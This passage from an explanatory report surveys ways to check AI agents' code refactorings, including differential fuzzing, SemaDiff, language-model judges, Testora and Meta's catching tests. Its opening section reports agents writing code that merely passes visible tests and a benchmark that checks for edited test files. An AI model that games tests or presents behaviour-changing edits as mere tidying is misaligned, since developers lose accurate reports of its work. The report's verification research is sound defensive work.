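*Managing the Stochastic* says that code that is hard to record in characterisation tests is often dead, handles errors that can't occur, or depends on the timing of several tasks. It leaves such code to a person, which fits the "unexplained" label.

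An agent that can see the recorded tests may also write code that satisfies them and little else. In another study that Wu and colleagues discuss, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 repairs that passed a set of generated tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed tests it had not seen. After the system used the generated tests to revise its repairs, 251 passed those tests, but 64 of them (25%) failed the unseen ones. A developer should hide some recorded tests from the agent and check that it hasn't edited the rest. The benchmark by Raghavendra and colleagues checks for edited test files.

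### Differential fuzzing

Characterisation tests cover only inputs chosen in advance. Differential fuzzing is differential testing on many generated inputs. Dristi and Dwyer used it to find AI refactorings that existing tests had missed, but they had to do much of the work by hand. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a tool that automates the process for Python and Java.

The tool takes the old code, the new code and at least one example input. A language model first writes a generator that turns random data into inputs of the right form, such as a sorted list for a function that searches sorted lists. The tool checks that the generator works and that the old code accepts its output. It then mutates the random data to look for inputs that reach new parts of either version, guided by a record of which lines and branches have already run. By default it stops after 1,000 different inputs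 or 60 seconds.

The result is a score. If *X* is the set of inputs tried, *R* the old program and *C* the new one, then

$$\text{sim}(R, C) = \frac{|\{x \in X : R(x) \simeq C(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

≃ means the two outputs are identical or both versions fail. A score of 1 means no input revealed a difference. Any lower score proves the versions differ, but doesn't show how much the difference matters. If one in 100 generated prices were in parentheses, change B would score 0.99.

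Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of programs. In half of the pairs, one program was a copy of the other with one small edit, and in the rest the two were separate solutions to the same problem. Where the programs behaved differently, the tool detected all the single-edit pairs and 92% of the others. Three language models that judged the code without running it detected 51% to 82% of the differences between separate solutions. Change B, which rewrites a whole function, is more like a separate solution than a small edit.

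The tool can miss some kinds of loss because it rarely tests inputs that the old code would reject with an error. Of about 459,000 inputs in the experiments, only eight made the old code fail. To keep the inputs realistic, the tool treats an input as valid only if the old code finishes normally on it, which also avoids many false alarms. But if the shop relies on `parse_price` to reject `"$5.00"`, and an agent makes the function accept it, the tool probably won't detect the change.

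The check also compares only what a function returns or a program prints. Deleting a line that saves an order to a file or emails a receipt would not change the score.

A perfect score is not a proof either, and a survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), warns against treating it as one. A rough calculation shows how much a limited run can miss. Suppose a change affects a share *q* of the prices that the shop really receives, and someone replays *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that none of the *n* reveals the change is

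$$(1 - q)^n$$

If one price in 1,000 is in parentheses, replaying 1,000 prices would miss change B about 37% of the time, and replaying 5,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply directly to generated inputs, which may be nothing like the shop's real prices.

### SemaDiff

Differential fuzzing needs two pieces of code that it can run separately on the same inputs. This is often impossible in a large project, especially if the change renames a function or alters its inputs. Ayub and colleagues' tool, SemaDiff, avoids this problem by testing the changed code through code that calls it.

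SemaDiff takes in a Java commit and looks for callers that the commit did not change. Because there may be none, it also asks a language model to write a small class that calls the changed code and compiles with both versions. The model then writes tests for the callers, and SemaDiff runs them on both versions. If any test gives different results on the two versions, SemaDiff reports that the commit changes behaviour. Otherwise, it reports that the commit preserves behaviour.

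In one of the researchers' examples, a refactoring looks like simple tidying. The method `getTokenList` used to copy its data into a new list and return the copy. The new version is shorter and returns a view of the original data. Code that only reads the list will work as before, but code that adds an item to it will now get an error.

Of the 183 commits, 95 changed behaviour and 88 preserved it. SemaDiff detected 53 of the 95, missed 37 and failed to run on the other five. It raised no false alarms. It was much less reliable when it classified commits as preserving behaviour, because 37 of the 123 commits it classified this way (30%) had changed behaviour. That share would be lower in a project where fewer commits change behaviour.

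The generated class exposed more than 98% of the changes that SemaDiff detected, while the project's own callers exposed about 15%. In half of the cases, no existing code called the changed part.

The researchers counted any added functionality as a change in behaviour, such as a commit that made a private method public. A rule against deletion wouldn't prohibit that kind of addition, so some of SemaDiff's alarms that are correct by this definition would still waste the developer's time.

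A more serious gap for this purpose is that SemaDiff can't directly call a public method that the agent has deleted, because its generated class has to compile with both versions. A diff finds that deletion easily, so it makes sense to list the removed units before running anything.

### AI judges

A language model can also assess a change without running the code. How reliable the assessment is depends heavily on whether the model is given both whole programs or only the diff.

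In April 2026, Gheyi and colleagues tested models on 226 known faults in refactoring tools, giving them both versions of each small Java program (3 to 28 lines) in full. GPT-5.4 classified 93.8% correctly on its first run and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.6%. However, 185 of the faults were compilation errors, which a compiler would have detected anyway. The other 41 changed the program's behaviour, and to get credit for one of these, a model also had to write a test that passed on one version and failed on the other. GPT-5.4 did this for 38 and Gemini for 40. GPT-5.4 also recognised 48 of the 50 correct refactorings in a separate set.

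These results may overstate the models' ability, because many of the fault reports had been public for years and could have been in their training data. The settings also affected the results. When the researchers removed the random variation from GPT-5.4's answers, it got only 24 of the 41 behaviour changes right.

Large projects don't fit into a single request, so Gheyi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 only the diffs of 44 refactorings to real projects. It returned "UNKNOWN" for 18, often the only sensible answer because the change was safe only if no code outside the diff still used the old version. The model classified 24 as preserving behaviour, but nobody tested the whole projects to confirm this.

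An August 2026 study by Oliveira and colleagues also used only diffs, this time of Python code. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, found 91% of the behaviour changes that a human expert had identified, but only 67% of its alarms matched the expert's view. The prompt told it to assume that code outside the diff was unchanged, and that anyone who renamed something had also updated its uses outside the diff. These assumptions reduce false alarms, but they also hide the error when an agent renames a function without updating one of its callers. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 Thinking still treated unseen callers as a risk, which accounts for many of its 133 disagreements with the expert.

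Ayub and colleagues gave the same commits to SemaDiff and to a version of ChatGPT that only read the changes. ChatGPT judged 86% of them correctly, compared with 76% for SemaDiff. But between 15% and 19% of the alarms from the three models they tried were false, while SemaDiff raised no false alarms and could support each of its alarms with a test. A developer could use a model to pick out suspicious changes, and then ask it for an input on which the two versions differ. Newer models will probably be more accurate, but they still can't identify a caller that isn't in the code they are given.

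### Deciding whether a difference is a loss

Once a tool has found a difference, someone has to decide whether it matters. Wu and colleagues argue that a difference is good evidence of an error only if the program should handle the input and the expected result follows from the requirements. Otherwise, someone still has to investigate whether the difference is an error.

One study of 638 automatic repairs compared each repair with the developers' own version on generated inputs. Among 257 repairs that researchers had previously labelled correct, 16 behaved differently from the developers' version. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were faulty and had been mislabelled. The other six were false alarms, caused either by inputs that the code was never meant to handle or by quirks in the developers' versions.

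Wu and colleagues propose recording five things about each judgement: where the tests came from and whether the repair system had seen them, which behaviour they covered, what determined the expected results, whether the tests ran as intended, and who settled doubtful cases. For change B, the record might show that the developer chose `"(5.00)"` after reading the removed condition, that the agent hadn't seen this test, and that the expected result came from the old comment. It would also show that the test covers only one form of negative price. A second developer could then judge the evidence without repeating the work.

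*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool that generates tests for a pull request, runs them on the old and new code, and asks a language model whether each difference in behaviour fits the pull request's stated aim. Pradel checked a sample of 164 differences by hand and found that 139 (85%) were intended. A tool that reported every difference as a loss would have been wrong about at least those 139.

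Testora's model answers five questions about each difference:

- Is the difference significant, or only a matter of wording or formatting?
- Could it be due to chance?
- Does the test use only public functions?
- Are the inputs legal?
- Does the new result match what the developer wanted?

Using GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, Testora found 60% of the unintended differences, and 58% of the differences it reported as unintended were correctly classified. Testora is too unreliable to decide alone whether to accept a change, but it can reduce the number of questions for a developer.

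One of the losses it found was in the scientific library SciPy. A pull request meant to let a function accept more kinds of array also changed the function's result for some ordinary lists of whole numbers. In one test, the result went from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The developers had merged the pull request without noticing the difference.

Testora found unintended behavioural differences in 30 pull requests, but 11 of those pull requests had fixed a bug by accident, so an unintended difference isn't always a loss. Reviewers can use a change's stated aim to help identify differences that need attention, but not to decide which old results were worth keeping.

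### Asking the developer

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests for risky code changes and looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. People and AI models filter out likely false alarms. In a small trial, the team then sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight of the 41 changes were bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures.

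That rate, 19.5%, is far above the threshold of about 1.1% at which asking began to save time in the earlier example, where a question took two minutes and a repair took three hours. Without the filtering, the 19.5% rate would have been much lower.

Engineers could answer the team's questions quickly, partly because of the wording. Becker and colleagues found that engineers could answer much faster if a message described the change in behaviour instead of showing them a failed test. They needed a few minutes at most to confirm that a change was intended, and looked at the test only if the change surprised them.

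The team also had a rule that suits a ban on deleting code. If the stated purpose of a change is to refactor or to remove dead code, any difference in behaviour is suspicious, because there shouldn't be one. So an agent that says it is only tidying `parse_price` should have to ask about change B, for example, "`(5.00)` used to give -5.0 and now causes an error. Is that intended?"

Change D has no difference in behaviour to describe, so the agent should report what it searched: "Nothing in this project calls `format_price`. Does another program use it, or do you still plan to print price lists?"
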